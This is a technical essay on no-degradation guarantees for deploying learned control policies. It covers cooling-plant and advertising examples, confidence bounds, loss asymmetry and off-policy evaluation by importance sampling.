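# No-degradation guarantees as a condition for deploying learned control policies

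## What does it mean for a new controller to be no worse than the old one?

A control policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. Engineers write some policies by hand and train others, called learned policies, on data. A learned policy usually replaces something that already works, such as the rules that run a cooling plant or the ranking formula behind a website, which is called the baseline. A no-degradation guarantee is a statement that, under specified assumptions, the new policy will not perform worse than the baseline by more than a stated tolerance.

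Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, observe that the manager of a product, a hospital or an investment does not usually let an untested policy run without some assurance about how it compares with the one in use. A stronger view is that a new controller should be deployed only with a guarantee that it is no worse than the old one, even if this means giving up average gains. Judging that view requires a definition of "no worse", because the phrase has several meanings and the same controller can satisfy one but not another.

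### The vocabulary, in one cooling plant

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes a learned controller for a large building's chiller plant, which cools the water that carries heat out of the rooms. Every five minutes, the controller receives a state made up of 50 sensor readings, including temperatures, water flow rates and which machines are on. It then outputs an action with twelve components. Some are setpoints, such as the target temperature for the chilled water, and the others are switches that turn equipment on or off. The reward for each five-minute step is minus the energy the plant used. The baseline is a rule-based program called the Sequence of Operations, which engineers built from experience and basic physics.

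The usual mathematical model of such a problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. Real plants fit the model only roughly. Luo and colleagues, for example, say in a footnote that their system is not necessarily Markovian with respect to the readings they use.

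The return is the total reward a policy collects over a run. Many authors discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The return also depends on conditions such as weather and occupancy, so even a good controller can get a low return during a heatwave. Performance therefore means the expected return, which is the average over all the runs the policy could produce, weighted by their probability. It is usually written ρ(π), where π is the policy. In the worked examples below, performance is a score on which the baseline gets 100 and higher is better.

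### Readings that can disagree

Most of the literature compares the expected return of the finished policy with that of the baseline. Suppose the plant runs under ten operating conditions equally often, and the baseline scores 100 in each. A new policy scores 110 in nine of them and 70 in the tenth, perhaps humid nights with the building half empty. Its expected score is (9 × 110 + 70) / 10 = 106, so it is six points better than the baseline by this measure. But it has a regression in the tenth condition, where it scores 30 points lower than the baseline.

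The average also depends on the mix of conditions. If humid nights grow from a tenth of the plant's hours to a quarter, the new policy's average drops to 0.75 × 110 + 0.25 × 70 = 100, and it loses its advantage over the baseline. If their share grows further, the new policy is worse on average than the baseline, even though neither has changed.

A stricter reading, which the example fails, asks for no drop in any case or group. An operator who insisted on it would prefer a policy that scored 101 in all ten conditions, even though its average would be five points lower. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) applies the idea to individuals. In its synthetic example, four patients each face a choice between surgery and medication at two points in time. Surgery at both points gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the patient-steps it leaves the patient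 worse off than medication would have. Surgery at the first point and medication at the second gives 29 and lowers that harm rate to a quarter. Which policy is "no worse" than medication depends on whether one compares total outcomes or how individual patients fare.

The case-by-case reading is easy to check for some systems but impossible to check directly for others. *Positive-Congruent Training* covers image and other classifiers, which are easy to check because two classifiers can process the same input.

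For classification, *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a negative flip as an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A new model with 92 per cent accuracy can replace one with 90 per cent and still produce negative flips on up to 8 per cent of inputs. Negative flips can be counted because both models can be run on the same input, but a patient gets either surgery or medication, and nobody observes the outcome of the other treatment. Li and colleagues therefore have to assume how strongly the two outcomes correlate, and they recommend trying a range of values because the correlation cannot be estimated from the data.

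Both of those readings concern a finished policy. If a policy keeps learning in live use, its performance while it learns also matters. Suppose the baseline scores 100 a day, and a learner scores 80 a day for ten days while it experiments, then settles at 110. Its final performance beats the baseline by ten points a day, but after day 10 it has collected 800 against the baseline's 1,000, so it doesn't catch up until the end of day 30. Learners are usually judged by regret, the reward lost by not having used the best option from the start. If 110 is the best possible score, this learner's regret stops growing at 300 after day 10, which is excellent, even though its total reward stays below the baseline's for another 19 days.

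*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) turns this concern into a constraint. A bandit is a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the one it picked. At every time t, the learner's total reward so far must be at least (1 − α) times what the baseline would have collected by then. The paper's example is a fictional company that cannot afford to lose more than 10 per cent of its revenue at any point, so α = 0.1. The learner above breaks this constraint on day 1, when it has collected 80 and the minimum is 90, and meets it again only on day 15, when its total and the minimum are both 1,350.

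If the guarantee applies to the running total, a learner can offset days below the floor with earlier days above it. Suppose the baseline earns 100 points a day and α = 0.1, so the floor rises by 90 points a day. Ten days on the baseline would put the learner 100 points above the floor, exactly enough to offset ten later days at 80. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) rules this out by requiring the expected reward of each round to reach (1 − α) of the baseline's. Under that rule, every day at 80 is a breach, regardless of earlier rewards.

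The last reading is worst-case performance, a term with more than one meaning. It can mean performance for the worst-served user or object, which Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, think may often matter more than average reward. It can also mean performance after training on an unlucky dataset. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, generated 100,000 random datasets, trained a policy on each, and reported the mean performance over the worst 1 per cent of runs as well as the overall mean. A training method can have a good overall mean but produce a very bad policy from one dataset in a hundred, and an operator with only one dataset can't average out that risk.

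### The standard form

For policies trained from logged data, most authors write the requirement in nearly the same way. In the notation used here, the version in Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, is:

Pr( ρ(π_new) ≥ ρ(π_baseline) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ρ(π_new) and ρ(π_baseline) are the expected returns of the two policies in the real environment. The tolerance ζ (zeta) is the largest acceptable drop in expected return, in the same units as the return. The error probability δ (delta) is how often the statement may be wrong. If the baseline's expected return is 100, ζ = 2 and δ = 0.05, the new policy's expected return must be at least 98 with probability at least 95 per cent.

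The condition allows a new controller to score up to ζ below the old one. Galesloot and colleagues call ζ a slack parameter and point out that a policy can satisfy the condition without any improvement. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses the blunter term "admissible performance loss". These losses can add up if each release becomes the baseline for the next. With a tolerance of 2, ten successive releases can each meet the guarantee and together lower the score from 100 to 80.

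A small ζ requires a lot of data. In the basic bound that Laroche and colleagues start from, the number of records needed for every combination of state and action grows with 1/ζ², so halving the tolerance takes four times the data. That number grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so raising the confidence takes comparatively little extra data. However, this form of guarantee doesn't limit the size of the drop when the statement is wrong, so in the remaining 5 per cent of cases the new policy may score 97 or 7.

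Some authors replace the baseline's performance with a fixed number. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lets the user choose a performance floor, and its algorithm returns a policy below that floor with probability at most δ. If the user sets the floor at the baseline's performance, this is the standard form with ζ = 0, provided the figure is correct. If the user believes the baseline scores 100 but it really scores 104, a new policy that scores 101 is above the floor but worse than the baseline.

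The standard guarantee uses the first reading, final expected performance. The policy that averages 106, humid nights included, satisfies it even with zero tolerance. An operator who wants protection in each of the ten conditions needs ten such guarantees. The simplest safe way to keep the chance of any error among them to at most 5 per cent is to allow each one a 0.5 per cent chance of error.

Whether a new controller is no worse than the old one also depends on what the reward counts. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) looked for a no-worse replacement for a pre-trial risk score used in Dane County, Wisconsin. The existing score flags an arrestee as at elevated risk of new violent crime at four points or more. When they treated a violent crime as between 1 and 11 times as bad as raising a flag, their method moved the threshold to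 six points, which cut the number of flagged arrestees by 95 per cent. At 11 times or more, it kept the existing threshold. The data and the confidence level (80 per cent) were the same throughout, so two officials who weighed violent crime differently could disagree about which rule is safe to adopt.

### Hard limits and robustness

A no-degradation guarantee is easy to confuse with a safety limit, partly because researchers call both "safety". *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) separates limits that must hold at every step from limits on expected total cost. A robot arm's torque limit must hold at every step, since exceeding it once can ruin the hardware. A limit on expected total cost allows an occasional breach if the average stays low enough. A no-degradation guarantee compares the new controller with the old one, which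 neither kind of limit does.

Galesloot and colleagues describe no-degradation and safety guarantees as orthogonal, so a policy can meet one and fail the other. Suppose the plant's chilled water must never rise above 8 °C. A new policy that uses 6 per cent less energy but lets the water reach 9 °C one afternoon a year passes the no-degradation test on energy and fails the safety limit. Keeping a spare chiller running day and night would prevent any breach, but that policy would fail the no-degradation test because it uses more energy than the baseline. Galesloot and colleagues also note that work on safe policy improvement, the family of methods that compute a no-worse policy from logged data, assumes the baseline is safe. If the old controller in fact overheats the water now and then, a new one that does the same still counts as no worse.

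Luo and colleagues kept the limits separate from the energy objective. If each breach instead subtracted a penalty from the reward, the policy could breach a limit whenever doing so saved enough energy. They also found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people concerned. Their controller discards actions that break a limit on the action itself, or that its model predicts will break a limit on later readings. The prediction can be wrong, so only the limits on actions are certain to hold.

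A new policy can be more robust than the baseline and still perform worse once deployed. Robustness is how well a policy performs when the model of the world is wrong, and a common measure is the return in the worst world that the data still allow. Suppose the data allow two worlds. In the first, the baseline scores 100 and the new policy 90; in the second, the baseline scores 50 and the new policy 60. The new policy is more robust because its worst score is 60, compared with 50 for the baseline. But if the plant turns out to be in the first world, the new policy scores ten points less than the baseline.

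The confusion can also lead to a good policy being rejected. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, the new policy returns 11 in the good world and −9 in the bad one, while the baseline returns 10 and −10. The new policy is better by 1 in either world. The standard robust test rejects it because it compares the new policy's worst return, −9, with the baseline's best, 10. The baseline would fail the same test against itself. The remedy is to compare the two policies within each possible world and take the smallest difference. This fits the operator's question better because both controllers will face the same plant.

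### What the probability refers to

The new policy's true expected return in the real plant either meets the required level or does not, and the 95 per cent refers to our confidence that it does. Thomas and colleagues write that calling a policy safe makes a statement about our belief given the observed data, "and not a statement about the policy itself". Two engineers with different logs from the same plant can therefore examine the same policy, and one may be entitled to call it safe while the other is not.

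The probability in a no-degradation guarantee can describe the reliability of the procedure that produces policies. In *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems*, Bastani, Bastani and Chen (2026) call a procedure valid if, for every possible instance of the problem, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the data, it either abstains or gives a correct answer. This is a frequentist guarantee. If the procedure were run on many independent logs from the same plant, it would give a wrong answer on at most a fraction δ of them in the long run.

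A guarantee that a procedure errs at most 5 per cent of the time does not mean that a policy it proposes is 95 per cent likely to be no worse than the baseline. Suppose no candidate policy for a plant beats the baseline. A valid procedure may abstain on 95 per cent of logs and propose a bad policy on the other 5 per cent, so every policy it proposes for that plant is bad. A procedure that always abstains is also valid, but it is useless.

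The Bayesian version supports the second sentence. Laroche and colleagues start from a condition that treats the log as fixed and assigns each possible environment a probability given that log. The environments where the new policy performs no more than ζ below the baseline must have a total probability of at least 1 − δ. These probabilities depend partly on a prior, a judgement about which environments were plausible before any data arrived, and if the prior is poor, the figure of 95 per cent can mean very little.

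Either way, the guarantee depends on assumptions that may be impossible to check from the log. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "semi-safe" if it would be safe were one false but reasonable assumption true, for instance that an average of reweighted returns follows a normal distribution. Their strictest method avoids that assumption but still requires the probability of each starting state, and the mechanisms that produce readings and rewards, to stay the same. These can change when pumps lose efficiency or tenants move out. Thomas and colleagues accept that their guarantees are only approximate where the model does not fit exactly, and they do not quantify the error.

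## Why can avoiding a drop matter more than a higher average?

An operator who requires a no-degradation guarantee will sometimes reject a policy that would have done better on average. Four premises support that choice: the baseline works, and its operator knows how well; a drop below the baseline does more harm than an equal gain does good; nobody can detect and remove a bad policy quickly; and estimates of a new policy's gain, made before it runs, are unreliable. Research papers tend to offer one or two of these premises as motivation. Some systems satisfy only one or two of them.

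### The record of the old system

Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, treat the baseline's expected reward as known, because a company usually has plenty of data from running its own strategy. In medicine, knowledge of the baseline may come from clinical evidence. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018) takes the current standard of care as the usual baseline and looks for personalised treatment rules that cause no harm relative to it.

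A new policy has no track record, and the baseline's log may not show how it would perform. Kazerouni and colleagues point out that a company can have a good estimate of its baseline's reward and still know little about other actions, because the log contains only the actions the baseline chose. Running the baseline for ten more years would make its performance more certain, but the operator might learn almost nothing about the alternatives.

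A baseline can work and still perform poorly. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) describe the typical baseline as well tested and reliable but often suboptimal. The baseline's record can also be less exact than it looks. Petrik and colleagues propose a practical method that treats the effects of the baseline's actions as known without error, on the grounds that the baseline produced the data. Laroche and colleagues call this assumption very restrictive. If the baseline occasionally tries every action in every state, the method treats the effects of all actions as known and becomes ordinary learning with no protection.

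A long record therefore justifies asking for more evidence about a new policy than about the existing one. It doesn't show that the existing policy is good, and an operator who has never measured that policy's performance can't cite its record.

### When a loss outweighs an equal gain

Wu and colleagues describe a fictional company, Zonlex, that earns a small sum for every click on its landing page. Its best engineers spent years designing the strategy that picks the page's contents, but the manager suspects that a learning algorithm could find a much more profitable one. However, standard learning algorithms experiment "wildly" at first, and Zonlex needs a lot of cash for its daily operations. An extra 10 per cent of revenue would be welcome, but losing more than that could endanger the business, so Zonlex limits the loss to 10 per cent.

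The effect of such an asymmetry is easy to compute. Suppose a new policy has a 90 per cent chance of raising revenue by 5 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of lowering it by 30 per cent. The expected change is

0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 30 = 4.5 − 3 = +1.5 per cent

so anyone who looks only at the average would deploy it. Now suppose that the bad outcome brings a further cost worth 15 points of revenue, perhaps an emergency loan or customers who leave and never return. The expected change becomes 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × (30 + 15) = 0. An extra cost half the size of the drop itself has cancelled the whole gain. Zonlex's manager would not even need this sum, because a lasting 30 per cent drop is three times what the company can survive.

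The answer depends heavily on the probability of the bad outcome, which is usually what the operator knows least about. If that probability were 5 per cent, the expected gain would be 3.25 per cent, and the bad outcome would have to carry an extra penalty of 65 points to cancel it.

A guarantee also doesn't have to lower the average. If a test always stops the policy when it is bad and sometimes passes it when it is good, the average gain is 4.5 per cent multiplied by the share of good cases that pass. This is higher than the average gain from untested deployment as long as more than a third of the good cases pass. If fewer than a third pass, the test gives up some average performance for safety.

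The most serious objection to this premise is that it mistakes a badly specified reward for a need for guarantees. If a drop does 15 points of extra harm, the operator can subtract 15 points from the reward whenever one happens, and maximising the average then gives the right answer. This is correct in principle, but the right number is hard to determine, as Luo and colleagues found with their cooling plant. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) note in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* that operators cannot directly express security of supply or machine wear in money. In the deployment they analyse, the engineers used the existing rule-based controller as a reference to set the weights on such terms. When nobody can put a number on the harm from a drop, requiring the new policy to do no worse than the current one is a crude substitute.

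For some systems, avoiding a drop does not matter more than a higher average. In a cooling plant that stays within its temperature limits, wasting a kilowatt-hour loses about as much money as saving one gains. An owner of a thousand such plants, each with an independent 10 per cent risk of a drop, could reasonably accept that risk for the 1.5 per cent average gain.

### Who carries the loss

An average gain across many sites can conceal large losses at a few, which matters to an operator with only one site. Suppose a developer sells the policy in the example to 100 sites, and whether it works depends on local conditions. About 90 sites gain 5 per cent and about 10 lose 30 per cent. The developer can truthfully report an average gain of 1.5 per cent, while the operators of the ten sites and the people who use them bear the losses. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that many research papers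 judge a learned controller by its average return over runs. That measure suits a developer with many sites better than an operator with one, whose result may be far from the average.

If the policy itself is flawed and the developer has sent it to every site, results at different sites no longer offset one another, and all 100 sites lose 30 per cent together. Laroche and colleagues describe this kind of release, in which learned policies go out to many devices at once.

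The people harmed by a worse policy may not be the developer's customers. *CSPI-MT* (2024), on safe changes to threshold rules in areas such as digital marketing, lists worse product experiences among the harms of a bad policy, alongside the marketer's own losses. One way to account for these people is to measure harm separately from the average outcome. Li and colleagues subtract from a policy's expected outcome its harm rate multiplied by a risk-aversion factor, β, and let the user measure harm against any existing policy. In an alternative they describe, the user fixes the harm rate directly. Neither version specifies who should choose β or the harm rate, and a developer paid on average performance has a reason to set β low.

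### How long a bad policy stays in place

The calculation so far assumed that a bad policy, once deployed, runs for the whole period. Suppose instead that the period is 100 days and the operator notices the drop and restores the baseline after one day. The loss shrinks from 30 per cent to 30/100 = 0.3 per cent, and the expected change becomes

0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 0.3 = +4.47 per cent

or about 4.5 per cent. A perfect test before deployment would raise this to exactly 4.5, so it would be worth 0.03 points. When the bad policy runs for all 100 days, the same test is worth 3 points, a hundred times as much. Quick reversal helps less if the damage happens at once. With the 15-point extra cost falling in full on the first day, the expected gain is 2.97 per cent, and a perfect test would add about 1.5 points.

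The harm from a bad update depends largely on how fast the operator can react. Laroche and colleagues give two reasons why the reaction may be slow. Software on many separate devices is hard to patch quickly, and in crop management or clinical tests the outcome of a treatment may be clear only after several years. A bad update could then stay in effect for a long time, and the operator could lose users' trust or cause irreversible damage.

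Several of the nine practical obstacles that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list for learned controllers have the same effect. Some systems take one action an hour, or one every few months. In online advertising and drug therapy, the reward can take months to arrive. Sensors may miss wear on a motor or build-up in a pipe. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) covers the same obstacles at greater length and adds that a recommendation service cannot observe whether a user has stopped responding because the recommendations were poor.

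Random variation also delays detection, far longer for small drops than for large ones. Suppose a site's daily revenue varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, independently from day to day, and the firm intervenes when the average since the change is three standard errors below normal. It would detect a 30 per cent drop on the first day. A 3 per cent drop would take about 100 days to detect, because the error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of days. By then the firm would have lost three days' revenue, ten times what it would have lost by the time it detected the larger drop. This is a reason to compare policies carefully before deployment, although a guarantee with a tolerance of 3 per cent would also allow the policy that caused the smaller drop.

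Many operators can limit the damage from a new policy without knowing anything about it. Zonlex's manager knows that internet companies usually run A/B tests, which show the new version to a small share of visitors and the old one to the rest. If 10 per cent of visitors see the new page, even a page that earned nothing would cost no more than 10 per cent of revenue. Wu and colleagues reply that finding the best option this way can take too long when the top two perform similarly, and that stopping early wastes potential improvement. These are fair objections, but they concern missed gains rather than drops. The case for requiring a guarantee before any exposure is weak for a website whose owner sees the revenue within hours. It is much stronger for a crop plan or a dosing rule, where a small trial is possible but the results come late.

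Garcelon and colleagues also study a requirement that applies only at set checkpoints, which they consider more realistic than one that applies at every step. A policy can perform well below the baseline between checkpoints, so the spacing should depend on how much loss the operator can bear in that interval.

### Why estimates made beforehand mislead

One source of error is chance in the training data. Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, study organisations that retrain a model as data arrive and must decide when to replace the one in use. More data help on average, but any single retrained version can be worse than its predecessor. In their mathematical model, a policy's value improves by μ per period on average, with random variation of size σ, and the probability that a replacement after h periods is a step down is

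Φ(−μ√h / σ)

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. If μ is half of σ, that probability is 31 per cent after one period, 16 per cent after four and 2 per cent after sixteen. Waiting reduces the risk, at the cost of keeping an outdated policy for longer.

Selecting among candidates makes chance errors worse, because a team that trains twenty policies and picks the one with the highest estimated gain will tend to pick one whose estimate was too high. *CSPI-MT* points out that acting on estimated gains alone can carry a high chance of moving to a policy worse than the status quo. It also criticizes existing safety checks as often too strict.

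A simulator can be wrong in ways that more simulated data will not reveal. Lademann and colleagues examined a learned controller for the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. The network has two units that generate heat and electricity together, a boiler and a heat store. The engineers had calibrated the simulator against the real plant, and over a two-day check its energy totals came within 6 per cent for electricity and 5 per cent for gas. The learned controller beat the rule-based one in simulation and lost to it in the plant:

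| | Simulation (90 days), rule-based | Simulation, learned | Real plant (3 days), rule-based | Real plant, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Total reward (higher is better) | −1839 | −1345 | −95 | −297 |

Three days is a short trial, and the plant started in a different condition for each controller, so the size of the real-world gap is uncertain. The larger temperature shortfall accounts for much of the lower reward. In simulation, the heat-and-power units ran for an average of 4.4 hours at a time under the learned controller, compared with 15.6 under the rules. This was a warning, because frequent starts wear such machines out, but it was not visible in the total reward.

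Deploying a policy can also change the environment in which its performance was estimated. *When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which other agents respond to a new policy. In Leduc poker, a simplified card game, 2.5 per cent of the updates that looked better before deployment turned out worse when the other agents adapted for one step, and 51.7 per cent did when they adapted for eight. In 51 of 90 test cases across two poker games and a collection of multi-agent games, none of the updates that looked best before deployment were among the best after it.

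Wang and colleagues prove that an evaluation method can rank nearly all policies correctly and still be wrong about every update that a training process proposes, if the process keeps proposing a switch between the two policies that the method ranks in the wrong order. They also show that if each policy's estimated value is within ε of the truth, the estimated gain from switching is within 2ε of the true gain. With an error of up to 3 points on each policy, an apparent gain of 5 could be a loss of 1.

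These problems also weaken the case for a guarantee computed before deployment, because it relies on the same data and simulator. Such a guarantee can account for chance. In tests on synthetic data, the method in *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), which adopts a new policy only when it can certify an improvement, kept the rate of mistaken adoptions at or below 5 per cent over more than 2,000 repetitions. But a confidence bound that accounts only for chance doesn't cover a faulty simulator or opponents who adapt. The Darmstadt controller would have passed a no-degradation test on total reward in the simulator. Unreliable estimates are therefore a reason to distrust predicted gains, and they support a short, supervised trial on the real system at least as strongly as they support a certificate issued in advance.

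### Trust after an early failure

A poor start can end a project before the policy has time to improve. According to Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, the first policy's performance often determines whether a system's owners grant access to it at all. Kazerouni and colleagues imagine a manager who lets a learning algorithm handle part of the traffic as long as the loss stays below a threshold. They are confident that the algorithm will eventually match the baseline, but it has to avoid being switched off before then. On this view, accepting a guarantee is in the developer's own interest.

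Experiments on trust partly support the worry. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports that an automated system's failure changes people's trust considerably more than a success does, even when failures are common (12 in 40 trials). *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) cites a pilot's opinion that pilots would probably turn off an automatic ground-collision avoidance system after one mistake, though one person's prediction is weak evidence by itself.

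Trust also recovers, at least in the laboratory. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 drivers rode in a simulated self-driving car that twice swerved hard into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by an average of 31 per cent when the first failure came early in the drive and 35 per cent when it came late, but the difference could be due to chance. Among drivers who experienced the failures early, and so had time to recover, trust began to rise within ten seconds of the second failure and returned to its earlier level during the drive.

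Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, asked 326 people to bet two dollars either on a robot arm putting a bottle in the bin or on a coin toss. They combined each bet with the person's stated confidence to get a score from −5 to +5. The score fell by an average of 3.4 points after a video of the robot failing to grip the bottle, and by 2.5 after a video of it freezing. Two later successes restored confidence. When the robot smoothly binned a reusable flask instead of the bottle, the score hardly changed, and 42 per cent of viewers took the mistake for a success. People in this study lost more trust when the robot fumbled or froze than when it binned the wrong object, so their trust is a poor way to detect regressions.

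Unlike a plant operator, none of these participants could remove the controller for good. Trust recovered because the machine kept running and then succeeded. *Understanding Is Key* describes experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant in which people relied on unreliable automation during faults, when they could not manage by hand. An operator with a working baseline has a comfortable alternative, and will probably return to it sooner and be slower to try the learned controller again.

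Some of this caution is irrational. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* quotes Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who coined "algorithm aversion" for forecasters' habit of choosing a human over a statistical algorithm even though such algorithms predict better. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* attributes part of this habit to people expecting machines to be perfect, so that any error looks like proof of a basic fault. Later studies found less consistent reactions, which *The guarded engagement loop* says may depend on the type of task and the user's expertise, among other things. A developer can sensibly plan for users who overreact, because it would really lose their business, but an operator who knows about the bias has less excuse for sharing it.

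Swapping the two systems is one way to separate caution from attachment to the status quo. Suppose the learned controller had run the plant for ten years and somebody proposed replacing it with hand-written rules. An operator who would ask for the same evidence about the rules is reasonably responding to the difference in track record. One who would accept the rules without that evidence just prefers the familiar kind of controller. So does an operator who refuses the policy in the worked example when a drop would last one day in 100 and do no further damage. That operator gives up an expected gain of 4.47 per cent to avoid an expected loss of 0.03 per cent, which none of the four premises justifies.

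## Can past records show that a new policy is no worse before it runs?

Past records can show that a new policy is no worse if the baseline policy chose its actions partly at random, each run contains few decisions, and the log is large. A cooling plant that follows fixed rules and makes a decision every five minutes fails the first two conditions, while an advertising service can meet all three.

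Off-policy evaluation uses data collected by one policy to estimate how another would perform. It requires less from the data than searching for the best policy does. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the data only have to cover what the policy under evaluation would do, so a log too limited for safe policy improvement may still be useful for evaluating one candidate.

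### Reweighting the old log

Suppose a website shows each visitor either ad A or ad B. The baseline picks each with probability 0.5, and a new policy would show A with probability 0.9. The log contains 500 visits with A, which brought 20 clicks, and 500 with B, which brought 10. The new policy would have shown A 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as often and B 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as often. Counting each click on A as 1.8 clicks and each click on B as 0.2 gives

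(20 × 1.8 + 10 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 3.8 per cent

compared with the baseline's 3 per cent. This technique is importance sampling, and the ratios are importance weights. When a run contains several decisions, its weight is the product of the ratios for all of them:

w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_baseline(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T) / π_baseline(a_T|s_T)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in state s, and T is the number of decisions. Multiplying each run's return by its weight and averaging over the log estimates the new policy's performance. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many logs, as long as the baseline had some chance of taking every action the new policy might take.

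The calculation needs no model of the website. The probability of a run depends on the policy's choices and on how visitors respond to them. Visitors respond to the same choices with the same probabilities under either policy, so those probabilities cancel in the ratio. This avoids the kind of simulator error that misled the engineers in Darmstadt. However, the operator must know how likely the baseline was to take each logged action, and a record of the actions alone does not include this.

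### From an estimate to a lower bound

A guarantee needs a lower confidence bound, a figure that the new policy's true performance exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ. Importance weights make good bounds hard to get because a few runs can have very large weights. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, show this on the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. In 100,000 runs of 20 decisions each, the average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible value was over two billion. Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the largest possible value, gave a 95 per cent lower bound of −5,831,000, which is uninformative because the true performance cannot be negative.

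Their remedy is to cap the weighted returns, replacing any value above a threshold c with c itself. Capping can only lower the true average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the original one. With n runs, and with Ȳ and s as the mean and standard deviation of the capped values, the bound is

Ȳ − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − s √(2 ln(2/δ) / n)

The middle term grows with the cap. With c = 100, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 runs, it is only about 0.009. A lower cap would shrink it further but lower the average more. The cap must not depend on the runs used to compute the bound, so Thomas and colleagues choose it on a twentieth of the log and apply it to the rest. On the mountain car problem, the best cap was around 100 and the bound was 0.154.

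### One candidate, one test

An operator with one new policy in mind only needs to compare the bound with the baseline's performance. An operator who also uses the log to find the policy has a further problem, because each policy tested is another chance to pass a bad one by mistake. Suppose a search tests 20 policies, all slightly worse than the baseline, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing its policy. If the errors were independent, at least one bad policy would pass 64 per cent of the time.

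High Confidence Policy Improvement, the procedure that Thomas and colleagues built on these bounds, avoids this by testing only one policy. The operator supplies the log, a performance floor and δ, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Put one fifth of the runs in a training set and the other four fifths in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose a single candidate.
3. Compute the candidate's lower bound on the test set.
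4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the floor. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", which leaves the baseline in place.

For each candidate policy, the search in step 2 uses the training set to predict the lower bound that the larger test set would give. Among the policies predicted to pass the test, it picks the one with the highest estimated performance. If none is predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound.

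With a small log, the search often finds a policy that does very well on the training runs but fails the test. One defence is to consider only mixtures of the baseline and a new policy. If the baseline takes an action with probability 0.4, a half-and-half mixture must take it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. The procedure chooses the proportion by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting on part of the training set and checking on the rest. On the mountain car, the strictest version of the procedure found its first improvement with 900 runs, and mixing cut this to 400. With 50 runs it never changed the policy.

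A better policy may exist even when the result is "No Solution Found". The search may have chosen a poor candidate, or the test set may have been too small to certify a good one. The operator can't keep sending new candidates to the same test set until one passes, because that would bring back the problem the split was meant to solve. Thomas and colleagues describe a repeated version, Daedalus, which collects new runs with each policy it adopts, but errors can build up over successive updates.

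A simultaneous bound, wide enough to hold for every candidate at once, is an alternative to the single test. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses such a bound for language models that generate N answers and keep the highest-scoring one. The method raises N above 1 only if the lower bound on the improvement is positive. Its no-harm guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds exactly only in the limit of unlimited data.

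### Three bounds and their error rates

The capped bound assumes only that the weighted returns are independent and never negative, which makes it very conservative. Thomas and colleagues therefore also offer two bounds that need less data but make stronger assumptions. The first uses Student's t-test, which treats the average weighted return as normally distributed. The second uses a bootstrap, which resamples the observed values 2,000 times with replacement and uses the spread of the resulting averages. It assumes the observed values represent the true distribution well, including its rare large values.

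They compared the three in 100,000 simulated trials at each sample size, from 20 to 2,000 draws. The draws came from a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail, and each bound was allowed to exceed the true mean 5 per cent of the time.

| Bound | Extra assumption | How often it exceeded the true mean |
|---|---|---|
| Capped (concentration inequality) | None | Never |
| t-test | The average is normally distributed | Less than 5% in small samples, approaching 5% in large ones |
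| Bootstrap | The sample represents the true distribution | About 5% at all sample sizes |

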